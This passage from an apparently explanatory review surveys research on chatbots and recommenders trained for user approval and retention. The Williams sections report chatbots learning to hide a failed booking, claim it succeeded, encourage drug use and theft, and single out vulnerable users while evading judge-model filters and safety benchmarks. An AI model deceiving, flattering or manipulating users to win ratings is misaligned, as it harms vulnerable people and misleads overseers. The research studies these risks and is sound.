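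Each tenfold increase in the number of logged replies used to train the reward model added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length. The paper's abstract mentions a gain of up to 70 per cent, but the largest gain reported for a reward model in the results is about 51 per cent.

The combined reward depended only on the user's next two messages, so it didn't give the system an incentive to influence users over several weeks. The rise in retention was a by-product of choosing replies that kept the current conversation going smoothly. Retention could have risen because the stories were better or because lonely people found a character hard to leave. Irvine and colleagues can't distinguish these explanations because they report conversation length, requests for new replies, star ratings and retention, but no measure of user wellbeing. The star ratings are little help, since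 users gave the top rating to 84 per cent of the replies they rated, and a reward model trained to predict top ratings had almost no effect on conversation length.

Chai Research says it released a best-of-four reward model in March 2023. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a later paper on Chai's chatbots, acknowledges that retention may not match what developers really care about, and adds another engagement measure, the average time spent per visiting user. In an announcement carried by the broadcaster WFMJ, the company claims that it has since trained its models on users' preferences too, and that this increases thirty-day retention.

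### Hearts and farewells

Han and colleagues retrained the chatbot itself. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can put a heart on a reply, but only about 0.1 per cent of replies get one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts. They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters on a weighted combination of predicted hearts, helpfulness and safety. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every version, while hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

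In a live A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, the 0.1 version got 9.7 per cent more hearts than the version without the heart reward, and the 0.3 version got 28 per cent more. The replies became more cheerful. With too much weight on hearts, the chatbot also began ending its messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often put a heart on the last message of a pleasant conversation, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. A reward for longer conversations would have discouraged these goodbyes, although both rewards are supposed to track whether people like the chatbot.

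As hearts increased, scores from the separate helpfulness and safety models fell, and the drop in helpfulness was larger in the 0.3 version. Users seldom put a heart on a refusal, so the heart reward also penalised appropriate refusals. Han and colleagues left such examples in the training data and relied on the safety reward to counteract them.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who give more of them are more likely to return. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of first-day replies with a heart was associated with 8 per cent higher odds of using the chatbot in the second week. But 10 points is a hundred times the average rate of 0.1 per cent. If the link were causal and held for small changes, raising hearts by 28 per cent from that average would improve the odds of return by about 0.02 per cent. The test is good evidence that training on a reaction produces more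 of it, but weak evidence about retention, and Han and colleagues don't report whether users were better off.

### A booking that failed

Average scores can hide serious harm to a few people. Williams and colleagues looked for such harm with simulated users, since repeatedly deploying a possibly manipulative chatbot to real people would be costly and ethically difficult. They built four settings:

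- In therapy-talk, the user describes a problem such as gambling, drug use or anger.
- In booking-assistance, the user wants tickets or a reservation, but the booking tool fails.
- In action-advice, the user is unsure whether to try something harmful.
- In political-questions, the user's question reveals an opinion.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote roughly 130,000 opening situations. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. The same model, with different instructions, played the user in every setting except action-advice, which used GPT-4o-mini.

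In one booking conversation, a user wants to take their parents to the musical *Hamilton* for an anniversary. The chatbot asks for the details, and the user gives the date, the theatre and the number of tickets. The chatbot then calls a booking tool, which returns a database error that the user can't see. The conversation is scripted up to this point, but the chatbot has to write the next reply itself.

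The simulated user rates the reply from 1 to 10 and answers it, and may then rate a second reply. The conversation's score is the average rating. Chatbots that admit the error tend to score badly. After each batch of conversations, the researchers keep the top-scoring sixteenth as good examples and the bottom sixteenth as bad ones. By default, this gives ten of each from 160 conversations per setting. They then update the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes replies like the good examples more likely and replies like the bad ones less likely. The updated chatbot holds new conversations, and the cycle repeats until the ratings stop rising.

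The chatbot learned to hide the error. Sometimes it claimed that the booking had succeeded, or asked for more information as though nothing had gone wrong. It also tried to talk users out of the trip, for instance by raising doubts about the weather. A user who drops the plan never discovers the error and so has no reason to give a low rating. The simulated error message also included an instruction not to suggest buying tickets after an error, which may have made the chatbot more likely to discourage the trip.

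Harmful behaviour appeared in the other settings too, often within a few rounds. In therapy-talk, the chatbot encouraged drug use, theft and violence when users wanted encouragement. One user, a pharmacist with a gambling problem, was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained chatbot called this borrowing and advised her on how to avoid notice. In political-questions, the chatbot tended to agree with users before training, and afterwards it agreed with even the most extreme views. In action-advice, it left out the risks, and more users went ahead with the harmful action.

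Action-advice comes closest to the patient strategy that the theory predicts. The chatbot influences what the user does next, the user enjoys it, and the chatbot gets a better rating on its second reply. But the researchers programmed harmful actions to go well for the user, which they describe as unrealistic.

The chatbot learned this behaviour even though the conversations contained only one or two rated replies. When Williams and colleagues tried up to ten steps, training was too unstable to increase the harm much further. The chatbot mostly exploited what users already wanted or couldn't see, rather than changing their tastes to get more approval later, so Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming" rather than "tampering". Approval can therefore be a dangerous reward even for a system that barely looks ahead. The experiments leave open whether a chatbot that planned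 over months would learn to change its users.

### When only 2 per cent of users are vulnerable

In the experiments described so far, every simulated user rewarded the bad replies. That is plausible for the booking error, which users cannot see, but few people in therapy-like conversations would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to relapse. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the simulated users in these conversations into two groups. "Gameable" users gave high ratings when the chatbot endorsed their harmful plans, and the others gave high ratings for sound advice. The chatbot received notes that described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on it, and the others as independent.

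Even when only 2 per cent of users could be manipulated into giving approval, the chatbot learned to identify them. It encouraged their harmful plans and behaved properly with nearly everyone else.

An invented example shows why the reward favours targeting gameable users. Suppose 2% of users are gameable and rate good advice at 4 and harmful encouragement at 9, while the rest rate them at 8 and 2. Giving everyone good advice earns an average rating of 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 4 = 7.92. Encouraging everyone earns 2.14, and encouraging only the gameable users earns the most, 8.02. The company sees a small improvement of 0.1 over giving everyone good advice, while the people at risk receive harmful encouragement.

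The researchers also tested one trained chatbot on two versions of a user who had been off methamphetamine for three days and asked whether a small dose might get him through the working week. The versions differed only in how the notes described him. The chatbot told him to take the dose when the notes said he was overdependent on it, but when they said he was open to other ways of handling stress, it warned him about relapse and offered to help him find alternatives. In the first case, its written reasoning included the aim of keeping him coming back, although its training had rewarded only ratings. Williams and colleagues caution that such reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its answer.

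The word "gullible" might seem to make gameable users too easy to identify, so the researchers tried other clues. In one version, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than before, perhaps because a reference to gullibility prompts a safety-trained model to be careful. In another version, both groups began with identical messages, and the chatbot could tell them apart only by how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and in 20 per cent with the others. When the clues are weaker, the harm therefore also reaches users who would never have rewarded it.

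These follow-up tests used equal numbers of gameable and other users. They show that the chatbot can use almost any clue that predicts approval, but they do not show that it could do so when the clues are faint and only 2 per cent of users are gameable.

### Safety data and judge models

One safeguard was to keep mixing standard safety examples into the training. This did little to stop the harmful replies in therapy-talk, even when safety examples made up most of the data. It did improve the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a company that relied on those tests could have concluded that the problem was solved. When only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the trained model scored no differently from the original even without the extra safety data, presumably because the tests didn't include the cues that triggered the harmful replies.

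The second safeguard was a judge model that filtered out harmful conversations before training. It often reduced the harm and worked best where the harm was easy to see. In therapy-talk and political-questions, the judge caught most of the bad replies, though the chatbot could still learn harmful habits from borderline ones that got through. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it began discouraging people from booking instead, which the judge often failed to recognise as deception.

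Williams and colleagues tried several versions of the judge, including one that followed a written set of principles and one that used rejected conversations as bad examples, but no version worked best in every case. A filter removes only the harmful replies that the judge detects, so training still rewards any that it misses.

### Later experiments on newer models

Williams and colleagues repeated their training on three sizes of Google's Gemma-2 model, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour rose in those models too. Later experiments used newer models and different tasks, so they test the general claim that training for user approval reinforces flattery and falsehood, but not whether a model will single out a vulnerable minority.

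In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to compete for an audience. A model wrote two versions of a sales pitch, a campaign statement or a social media post based on a real source text, and twenty simulated people chose between them. The model then trained on the winning version. In some runs it also learned to predict the audience's reasons.

With that extra training, Qwen's social media posts beat the original model's in 57.5 per cent of comparisons. The share containing disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent, even though the model had been instructed to stay truthful. Llama's posts also became more popular, but their disinformation fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent, which shows that the effect depends on the model as well as on the reward. Across all tasks and methods, El and Zou counted an increase in harmful content in nine of ten comparisons.

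Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested a similar question with real people. They trained two versions of Llama-3.1-8B on ratings of chatbot replies that 1,500 people gave in 2023. One version learned from everyone's ratings together, and the other also learned each person's preferences. Two years later, 530 of the same people talked to four chatbots, including these two and the original model, without knowing which was which.

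People rated the newly trained versions 4 to 6 points higher than the original on a 100-point scale. These versions also wrote longer replies and were more sycophantic, meaning they flattered and agreed too readily. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update for the same fault in April 2025. A separate model scored the replies on a 10-point scale, where sycophancy rose by 0.50 and relationship-seeking, in which the chatbot presents itself as a friend rather than a tool, rose by 0.63.

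Each extra point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.25 points higher, after allowing for length and other traits. Multiplying this figure by the increase in sycophancy suggests that sycophancy accounted for about 1 point of the improvement. The same calculation gives about 2 points for more specific replies, which are a real benefit, so the training strengthened good and bad traits together. The version trained on each person's preferences scored only about 1.5 points higher than the one trained on everyone's.

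Kirk and colleagues also compared what people said they liked with how they behaved. The chatbot a person rated highest was also the one they were willing to pay most for in 72 per cent of cases. But ratings and other stated preferences matched behaviour, such as which chatbot the person spoke to first or wrote to most, in only 30 to 39 per cent of cases, compared with about 25 per cent for random guessing among four chatbots. Conversation length may therefore be a poor guide to which chatbot people prefer, let alone which is good for them.

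Training on approval is not the only source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) examined every saved stage of models whose whole training process is public. It found that sycophancy arose mainly in the initial training on general text and the later training on example answers, before any training on people's preferences. This is compatible with Kirk and colleagues' result, since they started from a finished model and measured a further increase. But sycophancy in a chatbot is not enough to show that user feedback caused it.

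A friendlier tone can also make a chatbot less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) trained models directly for warmth. The models' error rate rose by about 8 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11 when the user had stated a belief. The cheerfulness of Meta's chatbot, which was trained to earn hearts from users, may therefore be a concern, though Han and colleagues' test doesn't show that this cheerfulness caused similar errors.

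Developers are also training chatbots on more information about users. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a paper at the ICLR machine-learning conference, proposes learning from people's follow-up messages and from rewards based on their long-term history with the chatbot. A model may learn more from a follow-up correction than from a thumbs-up, but a long personal history could also contain the kind of clues that the chatbot used in therapy-talk.

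### Are simulated users too easily fooled?

The gameable users in therapy-talk rewarded harmful advice because the researchers instructed them to. As with the simulated partisans whose views were designed to harden, the results show what training does if such people exist, but not how common they are. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority would be enough for a chatbot to learn to give harmful advice. The strength of that reply depends on how real users rate similar conversations.

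Real and simulated users seem to respond similarly to flattery. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each of their participants and rank the same four chatbots. Sycophancy raised a chatbot's chance of being ranked first by about the same amount in both groups, though the simulated users valued relationship-seeking less than real people did. The simulation was much worse at predicting individuals' choices. GPT-4o picked a participant's favourite 40 per cent of the time when shown that person's conversations, compared with 69 per cent when the researchers inferred it from the person's own ratings. Simulated users can therefore indicate which traits a population rewards, but they are weak evidence about which individuals would reward harmful advice.

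*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found a similar pattern in ratings of real conversations. Those flagged as having a moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, for example by weakening their judgement, got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations overall. The ratings show approval at the time, and users may have thought differently later. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and co-workers in which RLHF made models better at convincing real evaluators that wrong answers were right.

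El and Zou also tested the product descriptions on people, who chose the trained Llama model's over the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent. Training on a simulated audience can therefore produce text that real people prefer. The result is weak evidence that people were deceived, because misrepresentation in Llama's descriptions rose only from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent, too little to explain most of that preference.

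*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who noticed that a chatbot was flattering them, stopped conversing with it and used it only for practical tasks. But noticing flattery doesn't always protect people from it. One user wrote, "Out of loneliness, you begin accepting it." Comments like these don't show how common either reaction is.

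The objection therefore applies most strongly to the extreme results. Real people reward flattery and sometimes reward conversations that may weaken their judgement, but these studies don't show a chatbot learning from real users to encourage addiction or theft. Simulated users could end some of the longer conversations early but, unlike real users, they couldn't stop using the chatbot altogether. Quitting protects the person who quits but can make the training data worse. If people who dislike flattery leave, the next round of training will use ratings mostly from those who enjoyed it.

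## Platform tests of recommenders trained for watch time and retention

Google, Pinterest and the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou have tested recommenders trained for longer-term rewards on their own users, in experiments large enough to detect very small effects. These tests avoid the main weakness of the simulations, in which researchers had to program how users respond. But the companies can see only what people watched and when they came back.

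### YouTube's REINFORCE recommender

In 2019, Google researchers described a YouTube recommender named after its training method, REINFORCE, which makes each choice more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. Rawat considers it the clearest public example of a formal result in reinforcement learning being applied in an already sophisticated service. The system counted rewards over the 4 to 10 hours after each choice, and Google judged it by how long people spent watching. It was one of several programs that picked candidate videos from a catalogue of millions, and a separate model then ranked all the candidates.

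The system learned from logs produced by other recommenders, which creates a problem that Rawat illustrates with one of the researchers' simulations. Ten items are worth 1 to 10 points, and the old policy shows the worst item ten times as often as the best. A learner that simply reinforces whatever earned reward will favour each item according to its value multiplied by how often the old policy showed it. That product is the same for the best and worst items but three times as high for the middle two, so the learner ends up recommending mostly mediocre items.

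Off-policy correction removes this bias by multiplying each logged example by the ratio

π(a|s) / β(a|s)

where π is the probability that the new policy would show item a in state s, and β is the probability that the old one would. If the new policy would show a video 1 per cent of the time and the old one showed it 0.1 per cent of the time, each logged showing counts ten times. In the simulation, the corrected learner finds the best item. YouTube capped the ratio at about 20, because a few enormous ratios can make training erratic. When the engineers raised the cap to about 150, watch time fell by 0.52 per cent.

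The correction accounts for which video the old policy chose at a given moment, but not for how the user reached that moment or what the old policy showed in the hours afterwards, even though those later videos also contributed to the reward. It is therefore least reliable for the long-term effects that reinforcement learning is supposed to capture.

A second adjustment accounts for the system nominating many videos at once. With 16 independent draws, a video with a 4.3 per cent chance on each draw has about an even chance of appearing at least once. Raising its probability much further brings little benefit, so the adjusted training gives more probability to other promising videos.

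In live tests, off-policy correction raised the number of videos viewed by 0.53 per cent but had no significant effect on watch time. A second adjustment raised watch time by 0.85 per cent and reduced the number of videos viewed by 0.16 per cent, so people spent about 1 per cent longer per video on average. A company that counted only views would have judged this second change slightly harmful.

The researchers did measure one change in the recommendations, finding that off-policy correction nearly tripled nominations of videos from outside the ranks that the old system had favoured. We can't tell from this what those videos were about or whether viewers were glad to have seen them. Rawat also points out that the researchers never tested how much the long horizon contributed, for example by running the same system with a discount factor of zero. The gains might have come entirely from giving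 rarely shown videos a fairer chance. The tests are therefore weak evidence on whether the system learned to change its users.

SlateQ, another Google method from 2019, estimates the long-run value Q of each item. It scores a set of recommendations by multiplying each item's value by the chance that the user picks it and adding the results. This shortcut assumes that the user picks at most one item from the set. In a live YouTube test, SlateQ increased engagement compared with a system that ranked videos by immediate engagement. This comparison is better evidence of the value of optimizing for the long term, but it still measures success by engagement.

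### How Kuaishou rewards a quick return

Kuaishou's RLUR optimizes for rewards over many visits, rather than over hours as YouTube's system did. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works.

A session begins when someone opens the app. Each time the app needs more videos, the policy receives the user's profile, their recent behaviour and a description of the candidate videos. Other models have already predicted eight responses to each candidate: watch time, a short view, a long view, a like, a follow, a forward, a comment and a visit to the creator's page. The policy outputs a weight between 0 and 4 for each of the eight responses. The system scores each video by the weighted sum of its predictions and shows the six with the highest scores.

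When the user leaves, the system measures the time until they open the app again. The policy's main goal is to minimise

Σ γ^(i−1) T_i

where T_i is the time away after session i and γ is 0.95. The discount applies once per session, however many requests the session contains. If it applied to every request, the time until return would count for only 8 per cent of its full value at the start of a 50-request session, and the policy would have little reason to care about it. By the usual rule of thumb, γ = 0.95 gives a horizon of about 20 visits. That is 20 days for someone who visits once a day, but less than a week for someone who visits three times a day.

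Return times are noisy because they also depend on weekends, news and other things in a person's life. To reduce the noise, RLUR divides the actual time away by a predicted time and caps the result at 3. It also trains separate policies for very active and less active users, since very active users come back quickly anyway and would otherwise dominate the training.

A second part of the reward counts seconds of watch time plus likes, follows, comments and shares. There is also a bonus for reaching unfamiliar user histories, to encourage exploration. Cai and colleagues gave the second part and the time until return equal weight. But someone can watch for hundreds of seconds in a session, while the return term can't exceed 3. The paper doesn't mention rescaling the two parts, and without rescaling, watch time would have had far more influence on the policy than the time until return.

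The live test was split evenly between RLUR and a baseline, the cross-entropy method, which is a standard way to search for good ranking weights by trial and error. App openings under RLUR rose slowly relative to the baseline for 80 days, then sharply for another 20, and levelled off at 0.450 per cent above it. Daily active users rose by 0.2 per cent, next-day retention by 0.053 per cent and seven-day retention by 0.063 per cent. Kuaishou then launched RLUR across the app.

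### Why such small gains matter

In an app with 100 million daily users, a rise of 0.2 per cent adds 200,000 daily users. The baseline was also a tuned system, so these figures measure the gain over a method that already worked, and a mature service may have few larger improvements left.

With large samples, researchers can also distinguish small effects from chance. Suppose 75 per cent of users return the next day. With 10,000 people in each group, chance typically moves the difference between the groups by about 0.6 percentage points, which would hide an effect like RLUR's. With 25 million in each group, chance moves the difference by only about 0.012 points. Cai and colleagues therefore treat a change of 0.01 per cent in retention as statistically significant on platforms of this kind.

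The two groups in a test have to run at the same time. *AURO* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the chance of a user returning the next day ranged from about 70 per cent to 81 per cent over two weeks on a large short-video platform. A company that compared this month with last month could easily mistake such a swing for the effect of a new algorithm.

A small average increase can also include large increases for some people. If everyone who opens the app ten times a day opened it 0.45 per cent more often, each would open it one extra time about every 22 days. The average would be the same if 99 per cent of users didn't change and 1 per cent opened it 45 per cent more often. The second pattern would be much more worrying, but we can't tell from the published averages which one occurred.

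### One long visit or three short ones

We can work out what RLUR's return-time objective favours by applying the published formula to two invented users. Cai and colleagues did not report that RLUR split people's visits.

The first user spends 60 minutes on the app once a day, which leaves a gap of 23 hours. With γ = 0.95, the discounted total is

23 × 1/(1 − 0.95) = 460 hours

The second user makes three evenly spaced 20-minute visits. The gaps are 7 hours 40 minutes, and the total is about 153 hours. Lower totals are better, so this pattern scores far better than the first, even though both users watch for an hour a day.

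Over a month, the two users also spend the same number of hours away from the app. Their totals differ because the formula discounts by visit instead of by day. It adds up roughly the next 20 gaps between visits, and the second user's gaps are shorter.

The return-time objective doesn't reward long visits either. If the second user cut each visit to 10 minutes, the total would rise only to about 157 hours, still much better than the first user's 460, even though the first user would be watching twice as much. The first user could cut that total to about 230 hours just by closing the app halfway through the hour and reopening it ten minutes later.

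Whether three visits are worse for someone depends on their day, but the formula treats three short breaks that are easy to end the same as three interruptions to work.

The version Kuaishou deployed gives a weaker incentive to split visits. Suppose it predicts a five-hour gap for both users. The first user's 23-hour gap would score 4.6 but is capped at 3, and the second user's gap scores about 1.5. The discounted totals are then 60 and 31, a ratio of about two instead of three. If the predictions matched each user's actual habits, both would score 1 per visit and the advantage would disappear. The deployed reward therefore mostly favours getting people back sooner than the model predicts. A policy that moved the first user towards three visits a day could still gain until the predictions adjusted to the shorter gaps.

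Rewarding watch time can also discourage splitting visits, if people watch more in one long visit than in several short ones. The policy has limited means of causing a split anyway, because it can't choose a particular video, end a session or send a notification. It can only learn which combinations of eight weights tend to precede quicker returns. For example, a higher weight on predicted follows might bring up creators whose next video people come back to see. A video that breaks off halfway through a story would benefit only if it stood out in one of the eight predictions.

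Cai and colleagues don't report which of the eight weights changed, although comparing their averages would be much easier than analysing millions of recommendations. So we can't tell whether RLUR gave more weight to follows and comments or to watch time.

Cai and colleagues tested the effect of planning further ahead in a simulator built from Kuaishou logs. A simple version of RLUR that considered only the next return brought users back after 2.001 days on average. Raising the discount factor γ from 0 to 0.9 reduced this to 1.961 days, or about an hour sooner. The complete system reached 1.892 days, compared with 2.036 for the cross-entropy method. Planning beyond the next visit therefore accounted for only about a quarter of the complete system's improvement over the cross-entropy method. Cai and colleagues also say that a γ of 0.95 outperformed other values in the live system, but they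 don't give the results.

### Four later systems

AURO, whose developers include some of RLUR's, also uses the time until a user returns as its reward, but is designed to adapt faster when people's behaviour changes. *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) presents GFN4Retention, which also sets ranking weights but learns them by a different method. The Pinterest system that Wang and colleagues describe predicts what people will do later in the session. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) applies YouTube's method to music.

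| System | Reward | How far ahead | Main result | Measure of dislike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AURO | Shorter time until return | Until the next visit | Seven-day return rate up 0.0138% against RLUR | "Unlike" rate down 1.9% |
| GFN4Retention | Shorter time until return, combined with watch time | The whole session without discounting, then until the next visit | Next-day retention up 0.015% at one ranking stage; no significant change at another | None in the live test |
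| Pinterest, deeper sessions | Later saves, downloads and screenshots | The end of the session | Weekly active users up 0.1% | None reported for this reward |
| Session-level REINFORCE | Likes and the share of each track heard | The end of the session, with γ = 0.9 per track | Estimated reward up 2% over the best baseline, offline only | None |

None of the four asked users whether they were satisfied.

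AURO's live test ran for two weeks on a platform with about 25 million active users a day. Comments rose by 0.84 per cent, but total time in the app rose by only 0.03 per cent. The gains in retention and time were the least certain, with reported margins about two-thirds as large as the gains.

The "unlike" button lets users object to a video, so the fall in its use is better evidence of their opinion than another rise in clicks. But users rarely press it. In a sample from the same platform, they rejected about 1 recommendation in 900, so a fall of 1.9 per cent from that rate would mean about two fewer rejections per 100,000. Xue and colleagues infer that earlier methods relied on widely appealing items, such as very amusing videos or very cheap goods, while AURO found items better suited to each person. They cite the fall in dislikes as evidence, but they don't report examining the recommendations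 themselves.

GFN4Retention treats a session as something to generate step by step. It learns to produce each kind of session with a probability proportional to its reward, so if one kind scores twice as high as another, it should appear twice as often. A conventional policy would try to produce only the better one. The reward for a session is

(1/T) × e^(α × Σ r)

where T is the time until return, r is the immediate reward at each step and α sets how much those rewards matter. Like FeedRec's term for return visits, this reward doubles whenever the time away halves. Unlike RLUR's capped score, this formula keeps giving larger rewards for ever-shorter absences.

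Liu and colleagues tested it at two stages of a commercial video service's ranking process. Watch time rose by 0.56 per cent at the first stage, where it replaced fixed weights, and by 0.22 per cent at the second, where it replaced another reinforcement learning system. Next-day retention rose most among less active users, by 0.069 and 0.056 per cent. The offline experiments counted "hate" clicks among the feedback signals, but the live results include only retention and watch time. Liu and colleagues also don't report which weights changed.

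### A penalty that backfired at Pinterest

Wang and colleagues added several rewards to Pinterest's home feed and tested them on 1.5 per cent of traffic for three to four weeks. A reward for later downloads and screenshots increased "successful sessions" by 0.36 per cent and time in the app by 0.10 per cent. A successful session includes at least one action such as a save, search or download.

Another change penalised items that people enlarged and then left almost immediately. The first version treated any such view under a second as a bad sign. The home feed's overall figures improved, but longer measurement showed retention and engagement falling among less active users. Part of the improvement also came from drawing activity away from other areas of the app.

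Pinterest's engineers found that less active users often went on to do something useful after looking at an image for only half a second. They lowered the viewing threshold to half a second for this group and kept it at one second for the most active users. In a month-long test, successful sessions rose by 0.16 per cent, and people hid and reported fewer items. The first version had led to an action the designers did not intend, and the overall average concealed it. Pinterest noticed the problem because it kept measuring and looked at different kinds of users separately.

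A third reward encouraged people to develop new interests. If someone engaged with an item unlike anything in their history, the engineers doubled that example's weight in training. Saves rose by 0.42 per cent, and the share of weekly users who engaged with two or more kinds of content rose by 0.18 per cent. The second figure is direct evidence that people changed what they engaged with, not just how much. Wang and colleagues wanted to broaden people's interests partly because they believe this improves retention. Here the designers, rather than an algorithm, came up with the strategy of changing users to bring them back. Many users may welcome the change, but the test didn't measure whether they did.

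### Estimates from old logs

Matveev and colleagues trained their recommender on Yambda-5B, a public dataset of five billion interactions with a music service. The recommender earned 1 point for a like and 0.1 for a track heard to the end. YouTube's correction used the probability ratio for a single choice, while this system multiplied the ratios for up to ten consecutive choices to better account for what the old policy did next.

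They compared it with a simpler model trained only on tracks that people had liked or finished, and estimated the total reward of each in three ways:

- Reweighting the rewards in the old logs put the new system about 10 per cent ahead.
- A model that predicts users' responses put it 0.2 per cent ahead.
- A combination of the two put it 2 per cent ahead.

The three methods estimate effects in the same direction but of different sizes. The first also estimated a reward about two and a half times what real sessions in the logs earned, so its 10 per cent figure is unreliable. Matveev and colleagues acknowledge that offline estimates can't fully replace a live test.

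The researchers also checked how often each model repeated poor choices. They took the logged choices that were followed by the lowest total reward and counted how often each model ranked the same track in its top 100. A model trained to predict whatever came next did so 28.1 per cent of the time, compared with 26.5 per cent for the reinforcement learning system and 26.3 per cent for the model trained only on liked or finished tracks. Avoiding poor choices therefore didn't require planning ahead. The check sorts choices by later reward, so it doesn't show what music people heard more or less of.

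### Better service or a stronger habit?

The developers of these systems generally treat return visits as a sign of satisfaction. Xue, Sun and colleagues (2023) make this assumption explicit in *PrefRec*, which learns its reward from comparisons between pairs of histories, either from different users or from the same user at different times. A human or a program judges each pair and prefers the history with more frequent visits and more consumption per visit. The paper interprets this pattern as satisfaction with the recommendations, but someone developing a compulsive habit could produce the same history.

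To choose rewards at Pinterest, Wang and colleagues looked for behaviour that came before a lasting increase in use. They studied people who had been active on at most one day a week and identified the roughly 4 per cent who then became active on at least three days a week for two weeks. These people may have discovered something useful, formed a habit they would rather not have, or both.

Liu and colleagues hope that rewarding retention will discourage addictive content, because they expect such content to attract clicks at first and then lose its appeal. This is plausible for clickbait but less plausible for content that stays appealing, since the earlier models of impulse and habit show how people can keep returning to a service that benefits them little.

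Fewer dislikes make it less likely that people came back more often to videos they objected to more. But an "unlike" button records a reaction to one video, so it does not capture regret about a whole evening of watching. Dislike rates can also fall because the people who complain most have stopped using the service.

RLUR's gain grew slowly over 100 days. Cai and colleagues attribute this to continued training, which gave the policy time to improve, but the users could also have changed in that time. Kuaishou could test this more directly by freezing the policy from day 100 and giving it to people who had never used it. If their app openings rose by 0.45 per cent almost immediately, the policy had probably improved during the original test. If the rise again took months, the users were probably changing.

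The company could also return some long-term RLUR users to the old system. If they kept opening the app more often than people who had always used the old system, RLUR would have had a lasting effect on them. They might welcome that effect, for example if they had found creators they enjoy, so the company would also have to ask them about it.

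## Platform tests of fewer notifications, fewer ads and survey-based rewards

Google had already used one of these checks, returning people to the old system, to find out whether its ads were changing how its users behaved. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured "ads blindness", a learned tendency to ignore the ads on its search page. The results led Google to show fewer ads on phones. This is one of several cases where a company gave up clicks or visits at first and did better later.

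### How Google isolated a change in its users

Showing more ads directly increases clicks because there is more to click. Over time, it may also change how willing people are to click any ad. An ordinary A/B test mixes the two effects, however long it runs. Hohnhold and colleagues found that they couldn't subtract the direct effect because it varies with the season and with other updates to the service, often by more than the change in willingness they were trying to measure.

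The researchers solved this by showing both groups the same ads when they measured clicking. Google identified browsers by their cookies, the small files that websites store on them, and kept each browser in one group for about three months. One group first saw the changed ads while the other saw the usual ones. Any difference in clicking during the measurement then had to come from what the groups had seen before. Both groups also saw the same ads for a period at the start, to check that the groups were alike.

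This design gives no result until the test is over, so each day the researchers also showed the changed ads to a fresh random sample of browsers that had almost always seen the usual ones. Suppose that on day 60 the fresh sample clicks 5 per cent of the ads, while the group that has seen the changed ads all along clicks 4.6 per cent. Both groups see the same ads that day, so the earlier exposure has made people 8 per cent less likely to click.

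A learned change of that size could reverse a business decision. If the extra ads raised total clicks by 6 per cent on the first day, an 8 per cent fall in willingness to click would bring the total to 1.06 × 0.92 = 0.975 of its original level, so the company would get fewer clicks than before it added the ads.

Hohnhold and colleagues tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, people's willingness to click moved gradually toward a new level, which depended on the average quality of the ads they saw. The change after t days roughly followed

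L(1 − e^(−βt))

where L is the eventual change and β is a learning rate that was about the same in all ten cases. A shared rate makes early readings useful. If half the change always took 30 days, for example, Google could double the 30-day reading to estimate the final effect.

The researchers then built models that use ad quality to predict the learned change, and used these models to judge shorter experiments. In 2011, Google changed its ad auction to give more weight to whether people were satisfied after clicking an ad. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business.

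These tests are strong evidence that what a service shows people can change their later behaviour, since the groups were chosen at random and saw the same ads when the researchers compared them. One weakness is that people who delete their cookies drop out of the tests. Hohnhold and colleagues reply that ad quality reliably predicted the size of the learned change, which would be odd if the change were only a side effect of deleted cookies. The tests measured clicks on ads, so they show that people learned what to expect from ads, but not that they became happier. Google's staff, rather than a reinforcement learning policy, decided to cut ads.

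*Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments designed to track how members' behaviour changes with the number of ads they see. On the music service Pandora, a 21-month experiment found that listening time fell in proportion to the number of audio ads, though more ads also led some listeners to pay for a subscription. In an experiment on another search engine, however, users who saw more ads reported higher satisfaction than those who saw 17 per cent fewer, perhaps because a search ad can be what someone is looking for.

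### Which notifications are worth sending

A notification may bring a visit today, but sending too many can lead people to ignore them or turn them off. *Push Notifications*, a guide for practitioners, points out that when people turn them off, the service permanently loses this way of reaching them. It also cites Twitter as saying that most recommenders focus too much on the immediate response.

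Facebook used to score each notification by the predicted chance that the person would click it or have a meaningful interaction because of it. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes how the company replaced this system with deep Q-learning for some notifications. The state describes the person and the notification, and the action is to send it or drop it. The reward counts interactions and activity on Facebook, minus a penalty for each notification sent. The policy sends a notification when Q(send) − Q(drop), the long-run gain from sending it, is large enough.

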